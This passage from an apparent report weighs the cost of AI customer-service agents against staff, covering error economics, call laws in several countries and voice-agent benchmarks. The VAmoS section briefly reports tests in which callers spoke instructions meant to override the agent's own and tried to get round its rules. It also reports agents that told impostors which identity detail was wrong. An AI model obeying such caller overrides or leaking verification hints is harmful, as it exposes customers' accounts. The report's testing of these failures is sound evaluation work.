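So the result depends heavily on how many customers leave, and good figures for this are scarce. Parloa's *Consumer Patience Index 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by a company that sells AI agents, found that 34.9% of consumers had switched brands after bad service. That appears to be the share who have ever done so, and it should not be used as the chance that a customer leaves after one error. A firm would get a better estimate by scoring its own calls for errors and checking which of the affected customers were still with it six months later.

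Waiting matters because customers often don't know that anything went wrong. In a study by Meyer and colleagues, simulated callers judged 2,072 calls successful, but 54% of those calls had failed. The calls were deliberately hard, so the failure rate would be lower on an ordinary billing line.

Some errors usually cost nothing but occasionally cost a great deal. Zellinger and Thomson show how to calculate the average cost of such an error, using medical diagnosis as the example. They assume that a malpractice payout is $500,000, that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a real error, that a doctor faces one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, and that 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000)/(1/100), or 1 in 1,500, so the average error costs about $333. A firm can make the same calculation from its own complaints and settlements. For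 an AI agent, L_A also includes any legal liability for what the agent tells customers.

### Whether customers punish machines more

The example only assumes that an AI error costs three times as much as a staff error ($1,500 against $500). The evidence that customers hold errors against a machine more than against a person is suggestive at best. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which customers gave lower ratings to chats that the AI agent handled on its own. The researchers think the cause was how the AI agent communicated, not a failure to solve problems. They also found that staff were much less able to rescue a chat when they stepped in after the customer had become frustrated than when the AI agent had met a question beyond its abilities.

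These results suggest that L_A is somewhat larger than L_H, since an annoyed customer is probably more likely to leave. They don't give a ratio, because they are ratings rather than sums of money, and the experiment did not compare customers who had suffered the same error from a person and from a machine. Parloa's survey gives mixed evidence. Two-thirds of respondents would rather wait for a person than accept faster automated help with small losses of accuracy. Yet 85% said they forgive the member of staff who takes over from a failed machine, because they had expected the machine to fail. Customers who expect failure might be angrier with the firm for using the machine, or they might not mind.

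A firm can instead ask how much worse AI errors would have to be to change its decision. If a staff error costs $500 and the AI agent errs on 3% of the calls it keeps, using the AI is cheaper until each of its errors costs about $950, or 1.9 times as much as a staff error. If it errs on 5%, that ratio falls to 1.1, and a modest prejudice against machines would wipe out the saving.

### The threshold for sales calls

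Sales calls need a different calculation, because most of them fail even when staff do everything right. The firm has a list of leads (people who might buy) and rings each one once. Each sale earns a margin m, which is the profit before the cost of the call. Suppose a staff call costs $4 and staff sell to 5% of leads, so that they earn the firm 0.05·m − $4 per lead. An AI call costs $0.40, and the AI agent sells to a share s, which earns s·m − $0.40. The AI agent does better when

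s > 5% − $3.60/m

If a sale earns $100, the AI agent has to sell to at least 1.4% of leads, which is less than a third of the staff's rate. If a sale earns $1,000, it has to sell to at least 4.64%, which is close to the staff's rate. A cheap AI agent that sells badly can therefore be worth using for low-value products such as phone cases, but not for expensive ones such as kitchens.

The formula doesn't apply when the margin is below $80 a sale. Staff then lose money on the average lead, so the alternative to the AI agent is to make no calls. At a margin of $60, the AI agent only has to cover its own cost, which it does by selling to 0.67% of leads.

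The result also depends on the assumption of one call per lead. This assumption suits a firm whose leads are scarce, such as customers whose contracts end this month, because staff can no longer try a lead after the AI agent fails to sell to it. A firm with more leads than its staff could ring can leave the best ones to staff and give the rest to the AI agent, whose calls are then worthwhile if just 0.4% of them lead to a $100 sale.

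Sales calls can also do harm. Suppose the AI agent promises a nonexistent discount more often than staff do, by one call in 200, and honouring each promise costs $400. That adds $2 to the average cost of an AI call, and the required rate for a $100 sale rises from 1.4% to 3.4%. The firm should also count only the sales that customers keep.

### Four rival standards

People who discuss whether AI is ready for this work seldom use a formula. They usually ask whether it is as good as staff, better than staff, or cheap and good enough, or whether it reaches some round-number accuracy. Three of these standards can be converted into a maximum acceptable error rate and compared with the worked examples, where staff err on 5% of calls. Below, a standard is "too strict" if it would reject some AI agents that save the firm money, and "too lax" if it would accept some that lose it money.

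| Standard | Highest error rate | $20 errors (limit 22.1%) | $500 errors (limit 5.7%) | $500 staff errors, $1,500 AI errors (limit 1.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as staff | 5% | Too strict | About right | Too lax |
| Better than staff (half the errors) | 2.5% | Too strict | Too strict | Too lax |
| 90% accurate | 10% | Too strict | Too lax | Too lax |
| 99% accurate | 1% | Too strict | Too strict | Slightly too strict |

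Surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues include a milestone based on parity with human staff. The "telephone banking operator" is an AI that provides phone banking as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans", and handles one-off requests such as ordering a replacement card. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the combined forecast of 31 researchers gave even odds of reaching this milestone within 8.2 years, or by about 2024. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's review of the forecasts, gives the date as 2022 for the same survey, perhaps because it uses answers to only one of the two versions of the question, and as 2027 for a repeat survey in 2022. Alexander judged in 2023 that AI had not yet reached the milestone.

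*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The milestone ranked between two tasks that respondents gave even odds of being feasible by 2028. The survey defined "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. A bank could wait some time after that for a product it can buy.

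Parity is a good standard when errors are expensive and cost the same whoever makes them. It also has a moral advantage, because customers get service no worse than before, whatever the firm saves. However, it can badly mislead a firm about whether the AI agent saves money. If each error costs $20, a firm that requires parity would reject an AI agent that errs on 10% of the calls it keeps and saves $1.70 a call. If each AI error costs $1,500, the firm would accept one that costs $62.60 a call, compared with $30 for staff.

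Requiring the AI to be better than staff makes sense if its errors cost more than theirs, or if it saves nothing on running costs. Even then "better" is too vague, since an AI agent that made half as many errors as staff would still lose money in the last column of the table. For whole occupations, Grace and colleagues used a stricter test, that machines do the work "better and more cheaply" than people. By the formula, an AI agent doesn't have to meet both halves of this test, because a large enough advantage in accuracy or cost makes up for a shortfall in the other. The closest occupation Grace and colleagues asked about is retail salesperson, which is shop work. In 2016 researchers expected AI to outperform people in retail by 2031, and the later surveys gave a later date.

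The "cheap and good enough" standard is the closest to the formula. In an interview in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026), Gartner analyst Emily Potosky advises firms to find out whether AI can "consistently deliver the required outcomes at an acceptable cost" before they decide on staff numbers. The advice is sound, but a firm can't apply it until it has decided which outcomes it requires and what cost it accepts, and the formula is one way to do that. The calculation should use the staff's actual error rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a method for comparing the cost of AI and human experts, assumes the experts are almost always correct. If the broadband company set e_H to zero, its limit for $500 errors would fall from 5.7% to 0.7%, and it would reject many AI agents that are better than its staff.

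Flat accuracy figures are popular because they are easy to remember, and vendors can now quote one from a survey by Parloa, which sells automated systems. The survey's press release, *1 in 3 Americans would rather switch brands* (2026), reports that 85% of consumers would be at least somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved nine problems in ten. Parloa commissioned Propeller Insights to survey 1,001 American adults online in spring 2026, and did not weight the answers to match the population. In the *Futurism* article *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, Tangermann (2026) pointed out Parloa's commercial interest and doubted that such a system would be available soon.

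There are other reasons to be careful with the 85%. On Parloa's survey page, what looks like the same result (84.9%) is the share who would keep using automation that "consistently" solved their problems, so the exact question is unclear. It is also easy to say yes to a hypothetical system that works, and only 13.6% of the same respondents completely trust AI with complex requests today.

The bigger problem is that the survey's question doesn't distinguish between two possible outcomes for the tenth customer. If the AI agent hands that customer over to staff, nine in ten is an excellent result, and the firm pays a few dollars for the handover. If it wrongly tells the customer that everything is fine, the firm has a 10% rate of unnoticed errors, which in the $500 example costs it about $15 more per call than using staff.

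A percentage also means little without a definition of an error, as the audits of telephone staff showed. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI tools that write up doctors' consultations, found that the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. One vendor of such tools counted only major or critical omissions as defects in the 90.2% rate it advertised.

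Experiments on AI systems that work with a partner also support the case against using a single accuracy figure for every task. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how accurately an AI must predict its partner before acting on the prediction does more good than harm. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players lose a life for each wrong card, this break-even accuracy was 62% with five lives and 85% with one. In another task, some errors could never cause the harm in question, and for those the break-even accuracy stayed at 26% however large the harm. The same would apply to an AI agent that misspells a street name in its own notes, as long as the parcel still arrives.

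### What the formula leaves out

Staff errors are scattered, with one person forgetting the engineer's log and another misreading a tariff. But an AI agent that has misunderstood a rule will get it wrong on every call where the rule applies, until somebody notices. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all 14 AI agents failed the same three of the 100 tasks for the same reason. The customer's current bill was paid, but an instalment under a separate payment plan was overdue. The tool for looking up bills showed zero arrears, and the agents repeated the zero without checking the payment plan.

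The formula multiplies an error rate by a cost, so 1,000 copies of one error count the same as 1,000 different errors. In practice the copies may cost much more, because many customers with the same grievance can draw the attention of a regulator or a newspaper. They may also cost less, because the firm can correct the AI agent's instructions once, while it would have to retrain its staff one by one. The cost depends largely on how quickly the firm notices the error. Suppose the broadband company's AI agent handles 70,000 calls a month on its own, and after a change in prices it begins to misquote a fee on 3% of them, about 70 a day. At $500 each, the errors cost $175,000 if the company notices after five days and $2.1 million if it notices after 60.

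Checking a random sample of calls every day would shorten the wait. Lijo gives a statistical rule of thumb that if about 3/q checked calls contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below q. By the same arithmetic, an error that occurs on 3% of calls has a 95% chance of turning up within about 100 checked calls, or five days at 20 a day. The checker should be a person, or at least a very different system. All 14 AI agents accepted the same misleading zero, so a second AI agent might well have approved it. Six of the 14 used the same language model, so they were not entirely independent, but the other eight made the same mistake.

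Rare, very large losses are a problem even though L_A includes them in principle. Suppose one AI error in 10,000 costs $1 million, perhaps because the AI agent gives an impostor control of a business account. That adds $100 to the average cost of an error. If errors otherwise cost $20, and staff make the same rare mistake equally often, the limit falls from 22.1% to 7.9%. A trial of a few hundred calls would almost certainly contain no such error, so the firm would set its limit at 22%. The average is also a poor guide for a small company, which might not survive one such loss. It is safer to prevent these errors than to rely on including them in the average. For example, the firm could let only staff change the owner of an account, just as the broadband company lets its AI agent refund no more than $100.

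L_H and L_A include only costs to the firm, but an error can also harm other people. Lijo notes that the person harmed by an error is often not the one who let it through. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) reports that New York City's MyCity chatbot told employers that they could fire workers for reporting harassment, which is illegal. A worker fired on that advice would have suffered most of the harm.

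On a billing line, the firm can gain from the AI agent's errors. If the agent wrongly refuses to refund the $60 charge and the customer gives up, the firm is $60 better off, so L_A for that call is negative and, by the formula, more such errors are better. A firm that doesn't want this result has to add the customer's loss to its own. In the example, adding $60 to the $20 for both staff and AI errors lowers the highest acceptable error rate from 22.1% to 9.3%.

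## Checking what the law requires of an AI that talks to customers

The law affects how accurate an AI agent must be, because a firm may have to compensate customers whom the agent misleads. However accurate the agent is, the firm may also need people's permission before the agent calls them, and it may have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine or put them through to staff when they ask. These duties differ between countries, and several changed during 2026.

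### Who pays when the AI agent is wrong

The best-known decision on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline sells cheaper bereavement fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that a customer who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after the trip.

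Moffatt paid $1,630.36 (in Canadian dollars) for round-trip flights, applied for the refund within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline into February 2023. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that the terms of its tariff ruled out the claim, and that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the last argument amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tariff argument failed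 because Air Canada never sent the tribunal the relevant terms.

Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the firm owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

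The decision carries limited weight as a precedent because the tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out. But the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) describes its reasoning as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A firm would be unwise to expect a different result just because its AI agent runs on a newer model.

The ruling doesn't make a firm liable for every AI error. Negligence requires carelessness, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A firm that could show it had tested its AI agent on refund questions and checked its live answers would have a better defence. Rivers also did not decide whether a well-drafted contract term could protect the airline.

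The law also probably does not make an AI error more expensive than a staff error. Air Canada in effect argued that it should not have to answer for either its human representatives or its chatbot. The practical difference is the evidence, since Moffatt had a screenshot, while a caller who gets bad advice by phone often has no record of it. Even so, if one misled customer in 100 won $812, that would add only about $8 to the average cost of an error, plus the time the firm spent arguing the cases.

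### Consent for calls the firm makes

In the US, consent is the main legal obstacle to replacing people who make sales calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) forbids most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person who gets the call has agreed beforehand. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial because no person is speaking, as the FCC announced. The text, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), sets out what follows for a firm with an AI agent:

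- It needs the person's prior express consent, except in an emergency or under a specific exemption. If the call advertises or sells something, the FCC's rules require the consent in writing.
- The call must begin by stating which business is responsible for it.
- A sales call must also offer a way to stop further calls.

The FCC refused to exempt technology said to be as good as a human caller, so a vendor cannot avoid the rule by proving that its AI agent is accurate or polite. It also relied on an earlier ruling that a firm still needs consent when an employee is on the call choosing which recorded messages to play.

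Firms seldom have consent from the people they cold-call. A member of staff may make a sales call without consent, subject to do-not-call lists, but an AI agent may not. AI can still suggest what the member of staff should say, because a person does the talking. The rule doesn't affect support calls that customers make to the firm.

The Act sets damages for calling people without consent at $500 per violation, and up to $1,500 if the violation was willful or knowing (Tifft, 2025, *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*). In the earlier sales example, an AI call cost $3.60 less than a staff call, so one $500 award would cancel the saving on 139 calls. If each call counted as one violation, a firm that called 10,000 people without consent could owe $5 million. A firm that buys a list of leads therefore needs proof of consent for each name, not just the seller's assurance.

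The FCC's ruling is less secure than it was in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal district courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke discusses the AI-voice ruling among the orders that defendants may now challenge. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that AI calls still need consent. That view looks stronger because the word "artificial" is in the statute itself. A federal appeals court also described an artificial voice as including AI-generated speech in 2023, before the FCC ruled.

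The requirement for *written* consent has a weaker legal basis, because it appears only in the FCC's rules. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found that it goes beyond what the Act says (Covington, 2026). A federal court in Maryland agreed in March, according to JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* (2026). Both rulings leave the basic consent requirement in place. A firm in Texas may now be able to rely on spoken consent, but a national firm should still get it in writing, since other courts may disagree and written consent is easier to prove.

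The FCC then changed its rules on withdrawing consent, with effect from 25 November 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). If a customer opts out in response to an informational call, such as a delivery notice, the company may apply the opt-out to that category of call only. An opt-out from a marketing call still ends all marketing calls from that company. A company may also choose a single way to opt out, such as a key press, if it clearly tells people about it. Otherwise it has to honour any reasonable request, so its AI agent must recognise "please don't ring me again" in the middle of a conversation and record it.

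None of these changes allows AI cold calls for sales. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a waiver that would let political groups use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones, but it would not cover businesses making sales calls (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, Associated Press).

European law has a similar rule. Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 allows marketing through automated calling systems "without human intervention" only to people who have consented. In the UK, regulation 19 of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 requires consent for automated marketing calls that play sounds other than "live speech". Both rules predate AI agents, but they seem to cover a system that dials by itself and talks in a synthetic voice.

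### Saying that it is an AI

In the EU, providers of chatbots and other AI systems that deal directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that this duty, in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the same date for the start of enforcement.

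The date is easy to get wrong because the EU amended the Act in July 2026, through a law called the Digital Omnibus, and postponed other parts. The rules for high-risk AI systems, for example, now start in December 2027. The Omnibus delayed only certain obligations within Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, and were on the market before August, had until 2 December 2026 to meet the separate rules on AI-generated content. That extension, which probably covered the speech of many voice AI agents, has now ended.

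The duty to inform customers falls on the provider, which is broadly the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. If the broadband company builds its own AI agent, it is the provider. If it buys one, it should check that the agent tells callers it is an AI. Article 50 makes an exception where this is obvious, but relying on that exception is risky if the agent's voice sounds human.

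A sentence at the start of a billing call costs almost nothing. On a sales call, it may also put some customers off buying.

US rules are patchier. The FCC's rules on artificial voices require a call to identify the business behind it, which doesn't tell the customer that the voice is an AI. In 2024, the FCC proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and transparency requirements for them. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A firm that clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law applies online, so it covers some sales chats but apparently not ordinary phone calls.

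### Reaching a person on request

Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025* (2025), goes furthest. Its preamble accepts that firms will use AI to communicate with customers but describes it as fundamental that customers can reach a trained person if they wish. Its definition of customer service refers to an obligation to provide a human being rather than a machine whenever the customer asks. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and firms have until 28 December 2026 to comply (KPMG, 2026).

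The law covers utilities, passenger transport, post, telecoms and financial services whatever the firm's size. It also covers other consumer businesses with at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million in assets. It applies to foreign firms that serve customers in Spain, and firms remain covered if they outsource the calls. Sector rules take precedence for telecoms and finance, so the broadband company would need to check those first.

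A firm also has to prove that it complied, so it should log every request to speak to a person and what happened next. When a customer complains, the firm must provide a reference number and written confirmation. An AI agent that says it has recorded a complaint when it hasn't would put the firm in breach of the law.

Monlex, in advice to Spanish businesses, interprets the right to speak to a person as requiring a bot to let customers switch to one at any point in the contact, including the start. It also tells businesses to measure whether they meet a standard of answering 95% of customers within three minutes. That standard may affect staffing more than the right itself does. Even if few customers ask for a person, a business needs enough staff on each shift to answer them quickly, including when the AI agent breaks down and everyone asks at once.

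If callers have a right to a person, the firm can also only partly control the handover rate. In the earlier example, the saving on running costs would disappear if two-thirds of callers asked for a person, the share of Parloa's respondents who said they would rather wait for one. Fewer would probably ask, since people who say they would wait may not do so on a real call. A caller who asks at once also costs the firm less than one who asks after five minutes with the AI agent.

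EU law gives consumers a narrower right in financial services. Under Directive 2023/2673, which member states had to apply from June 2026, a consumer who deals with a chatbot or similar online tool before signing a distance contract can ask for human intervention.

In July 2025, Senators Gallego and Justice introduced a bill in the US Congress that would create a broader right. The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would require firms to say at the start of each contact that they are using AI, and to transfer customers on request to a person in the United States. It covers sales as well as support, because it applies to any telecommunication between a consumer and a business "in furtherance of commerce". Firms would have to certify each year whether they had complied, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules. A firm that paired an AI agent with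 cheap offshore staff would need staff in the United States for these transfers. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to the tracking service LegiPlex.

The FCC (2026) has proposed a similar right to move from a foreign call centre to a representative in the US, though the proposal is about where staff work, not about AI. Steptoe's *Press 1 for America* (2026) explains that the proposal would apply to communications providers, and that the FCC is considering whether to extend some of the rules to other firms that the TCPA covers.

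### Duties by type of call

| Type of call | Duty | Effect on replacing staff |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact in which the AI agent gives information (British Columbia) | Take reasonable care that the information is accurate | Allowed, but errors cost more |
| Sales call to someone who has not consented (US) | Do not use an AI voice | Staff have to make the call |
| Sales call to someone who has consented (US) | Have written consent under the FCC's rules, name the firm and offer an opt-out | The AI agent can make the call |
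| Call about a customer's own order or bill (US) | Have prior consent, which can be spoken, and name the firm | The AI agent can make the call |
| Incoming call or chat (EU) | Make clear that it is an AI | Little effect on support, but possibly fewer sales |
| Incoming support call (Spain, by 28 December 2026) | Provide a person on request | The firm has to keep some staff |
| Incoming call (US, if Congress passes the bill) | Say that it is an AI and transfer to a person in the US on request | The firm would have to keep some US staff |

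## Testing the AI on simulated support calls

Once a firm knows which calls an AI agent may legally take and how accurate it must be on them, it can test the agent before any customer speaks to it. In a simulated test, another AI system plays the customer, and the accounts and refunds are fictional, so mistakes don't affect real customers. The firm can replay the same calls whenever it changes the agent's instructions. Most of the public tests come from companies with a product to sell, such as Sierra, Veris AI and ServiceNow.

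### How a simulated call works

Each test case gives the simulated customer a brief on who they are, what they want, what they know and what they will accept. The AI agent gets the firm's written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. They then talk by text or voice while the AI agent works on a fresh copy of a small database. Afterwards, software checks the final records, and a language model usually checks what the AI agent said. The main score is task completion, the share of calls in which every required statement and record change was correct.

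Meyer and colleagues give a worked example from VAmoS Energy, their test on the billing line of a fictional electricity company. A caller asks whether her account has paperless billing and then wants to switch it on. To pass, the AI agent has to:

1. ask for her account number, full name and one more detail, such as her postcode or the amount of her last bill, and check them with a tool
2. look up the account and tell her the current setting
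3. read out the email address on file and wait for her to confirm it
4. switch on paperless billing.

The grader checks that the AI agent neither used nor revealed account data before step 1 succeeded, that it confirmed the address before making the change, and that it made exactly the expected change. An AI agent that switches the setting and then reads out the address fails the call, even though the database ends up correct. If the address is out of date, the customer's bills will go to a mailbox that she no longer opens.

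### Written chat is ahead of speech

The best-known tests are the τ-bench family, which Sierra started in 2024 with simulated customers who type. For τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues turned 278 of the typed tasks into phone calls to an airline, a shop and a phone company. They kept the policies, tools and correct answers the same, so the voice and text scores measure performance on the same tasks.

The best text models that reason before they answer complete about 85% of these tasks. The best voice model completed 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, according to Ray and colleagues. Most of that gain, 29 points, came within about two months, when xAI released a voice model that can reason. By April 2026 the best voice model had overtaken GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason and completes 54%.

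Voice scores have risen since. In early December 2026, Phonic 1.1 had the highest τ-Voice score, 82.8%, on the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. Phonic 1 came second with 79.9%, followed by Gemini 4 Live (75.0%), OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 with the Astra model in the background (74.5%) and Grok Voice 3.0 (71.6%).

These figures don't show a rise from 67% to 83%, because different organisations ran the tests in different ways. The xAI model that scored 67% with Sierra got 52.1% when Artificial Analysis ran it, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. Artificial Analysis has since adopted a second version of the test, with a different simulated caller and 50 tasks for each industry. Its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable.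 Several older models on the leaderboard still have their spring scores, so it seems to mix both versions. Still, the best voice models now clearly complete most of these calls.

Scores on text tests have also improved. On the phone-company tasks, where GPT-5 scored 90%, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. But in these tasks the AI agent gets a single policy document, while in a newer banking test it has to find the relevant rule among 698 documents. That may be harder, as it was for Medicare's telephone staff in 2004 when a question needed two scripts. A firm with a large rulebook should therefore test whether its AI agent can find the right rule.

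Better hearing alone would not close the gap between voice and text. Two reviewers examined 43 failed calls on tasks that text models could do but most voice models failed, even with clear audio. The AI agent's faulty reasoning caused 13 of the failures, mishearing caused 10, and the simulated caller caused 9. Most of the rest were invented claims or calls that ran out of time. Text models also have more time to reason, because callers notice any delay on the phone. An AI agent will probably be ready for a firm's chat line before its phone line.

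### What noise, accents and interruptions change

Ray and colleagues ran the calls under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, speak in a quiet place over phone-quality audio, and wait their turn. The realistic condition adds other accents, street or indoor noise, audio gaps and muffling, coughs, remarks to other people in the room, and interruptions. The three voice models in the original study, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, completed 31% to 51% of clean calls and 26% to 38% of realistic ones. On the shop calls, the researchers also added the difficulties separately.

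| Shop calls completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and side remarks | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything together | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

OpenAI's model was by far the best on clean calls, but its performance fell the most under realistic conditions. Accents reduced performance the most on average but barely affected Google's model. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the figures are only a rough guide. A firm should test with voices like those of its own customers, because a model that does well on average may still fail one group of them.

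In one three-minute call under these conditions, a customer on a noisy street rings a shop to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. Eight seconds in, the AI agent talks over the customer's opening sentence. When it asks which problem to deal with first, the customer answers "Jigsaw first" before it finishes asking, and it then stays silent for five seconds. Later the customer says "Give me a moment" to somebody else, and the AI agent stops to reply. It then talks over the customer, who is trying to confirm the order number. A moment later it correctly keeps talking when the customer says "mm-hmm".

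No model handled all of these moments well. OpenAI's model answered every time the caller finished speaking, but on average it ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and side remarks that needed no answer. xAI's model ignored 57% of them but interrupted callers about 84 times per 100 turns. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated caller is more patient than a real one. Some real customers would have hung up on the jigsaw call.

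### Misheard names, numbers and email addresses

On a billing call, the AI agent may need an account number, a name, a postcode, an email address and an amount. If it hears each correctly 95% of the time and never catches its mistakes, it gets all five right on 77% of calls. At 99% each, it gets all five right on 95% of calls.

Bogavelli and colleagues looked for this effect in EVA-Bench, which has 213 scenarios about flights, healthcare personnel matters, and IT support. Seven of the 12 systems they tested were chains that turn speech into text first. Chains that transcribed fewer than 70% of the key details correctly left the right records on 37% of calls, compared with 60% for the other chains. Across the seven chains, the correlation between transcribing key details correctly and leaving the right records was 0.93. But seven is a small sample, and the chains with the best speech recognition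 may also have had better language models, so mishearing may not explain the whole difference.

Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, is roughly the share of words that come out wrong, so it barely changes when one wrong character makes a confirmation code useless. A firm should instead count how often the system gets each name, number and address exactly right. Artificial Analysis does this in τ-Entity, a test of 200 tasks in which the AI agent phones a customer of a clinic, garage or hotel to collect one missing detail. The agent decides whether to ask for a spelling or read the answer back. It passes a task only if it gets the exact value three times, once with ordinary sound, once with heavy line noise and once with heavy distortion of the customer's speech.

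Simulated voices may be easier for an AI to understand than real ones. Sierra's μ-Bench instead tests speech recognition on 4,270 snippets from real customer calls, which people transcribed by hand, according to Victor Barres, who helped create τ-Voice. A firm could build a small test like this from its own recorded calls in a few days and use it to compare suppliers.

A firm can also design its tools to tolerate mishearing. The identity check in VAmoS Energy accepts some names that sound like the one on file, though it rejects "Kamila" for "Camila" because the first letters differ. Of the roughly 1,140 calls that passed before the researchers removed faulty ones, 336 passed only because of this leniency. The caller must still give the account number and one more detail, so accepting similar names seems a sensible trade-off.

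### Longer calls, television and satisfied callers

Meyer and colleagues have published two tests from Veris AI. In VAmoS Bench (July 2026), 11 voice AI agents answered calls to a fictional bank's card line. The best agent completed 71.0% of its calls and the worst 43.0%. The agents were better at resisting manipulation than at doing long jobs. They completed 73.4% of calls in which the caller tried to get round the rules, 65.8% of simple calls and 52.2% of calls with several dependent steps. In one scenario, the caller spoke instructions intended to override the AI agent's own, and 32 of the 33 calls passed.

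In this test, changing the models also affected the score far more than changing the software that connected them. Two chains with the same models, connected by different software, scored 71.0% and 70.3%. When the researchers replaced all the models in the better chain with NVIDIA's, its score fell to 43.0%. Part of the drop came from the new speech program, which failed to start on 33 of 300 calls, so those customers would have heard nothing.

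VAmoS Energy (September 2026) is harder. Callers make two to four requests each, some are angry, and many calls have background noise. Fourteen voice AI agents completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of the calls. Grok Voice came first (44.7%), followed by Gemini 3.8 Live (40.1%) and GPT-Live-1 (39.2%), but their margins of error overlap, so the order of the top three could easily change.

| Calls in VAmoS Energy | Completed, all 14 AI agents |
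|---|---|
| Two requests | 56.3% |
| Three requests | 34.9% |
| Four requests | 23.8% |
| Quiet background | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

The fall in the success rate from two requests to four is about what we would expect if an AI agent got each request right 70% to 75% of the time and a single miss failed the call. An agent with a respectable score on single requests can therefore do badly when customers make several requests in one call. This is a rough guide, because the three groups contain different tasks and only six of the 100 tasks have two requests. A firm can count how many requests its own customers make per call and apply the same arithmetic.

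Background television hurt the AI agents' performance far more than street noise did, because it contains speech. The agents mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it, or stopped partway through their own replies, and nine of the 14 completed fewer than 5% of these calls. The set-up was partly to blame, because the researchers ran OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and switched off noise removal in Vapi, another of the systems. A better configuration might recover much of the loss, so a firm should run its own test with a television playing before it trusts a vendor's claims about background speech.

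On 99.0% of calls, the AI agents neither used nor revealed account data before the caller had passed the identity check, but they made the right changes to the account on only 54.8%. The 99.0% doesn't show that they identified callers well, because an agent that never manages to identify the caller also counts toward that figure as long as it reveals nothing. The tools' design probably helps the agents follow the identity rules. In VAmoS Bench, some agents told impostors which detail was wrong. In VAmoS Energy, the identity-check tool doesn't show the agent which detail failed, and the other account tools stay locked until the check succeeds. A firm can copy this design instead of relying on a written instruction.

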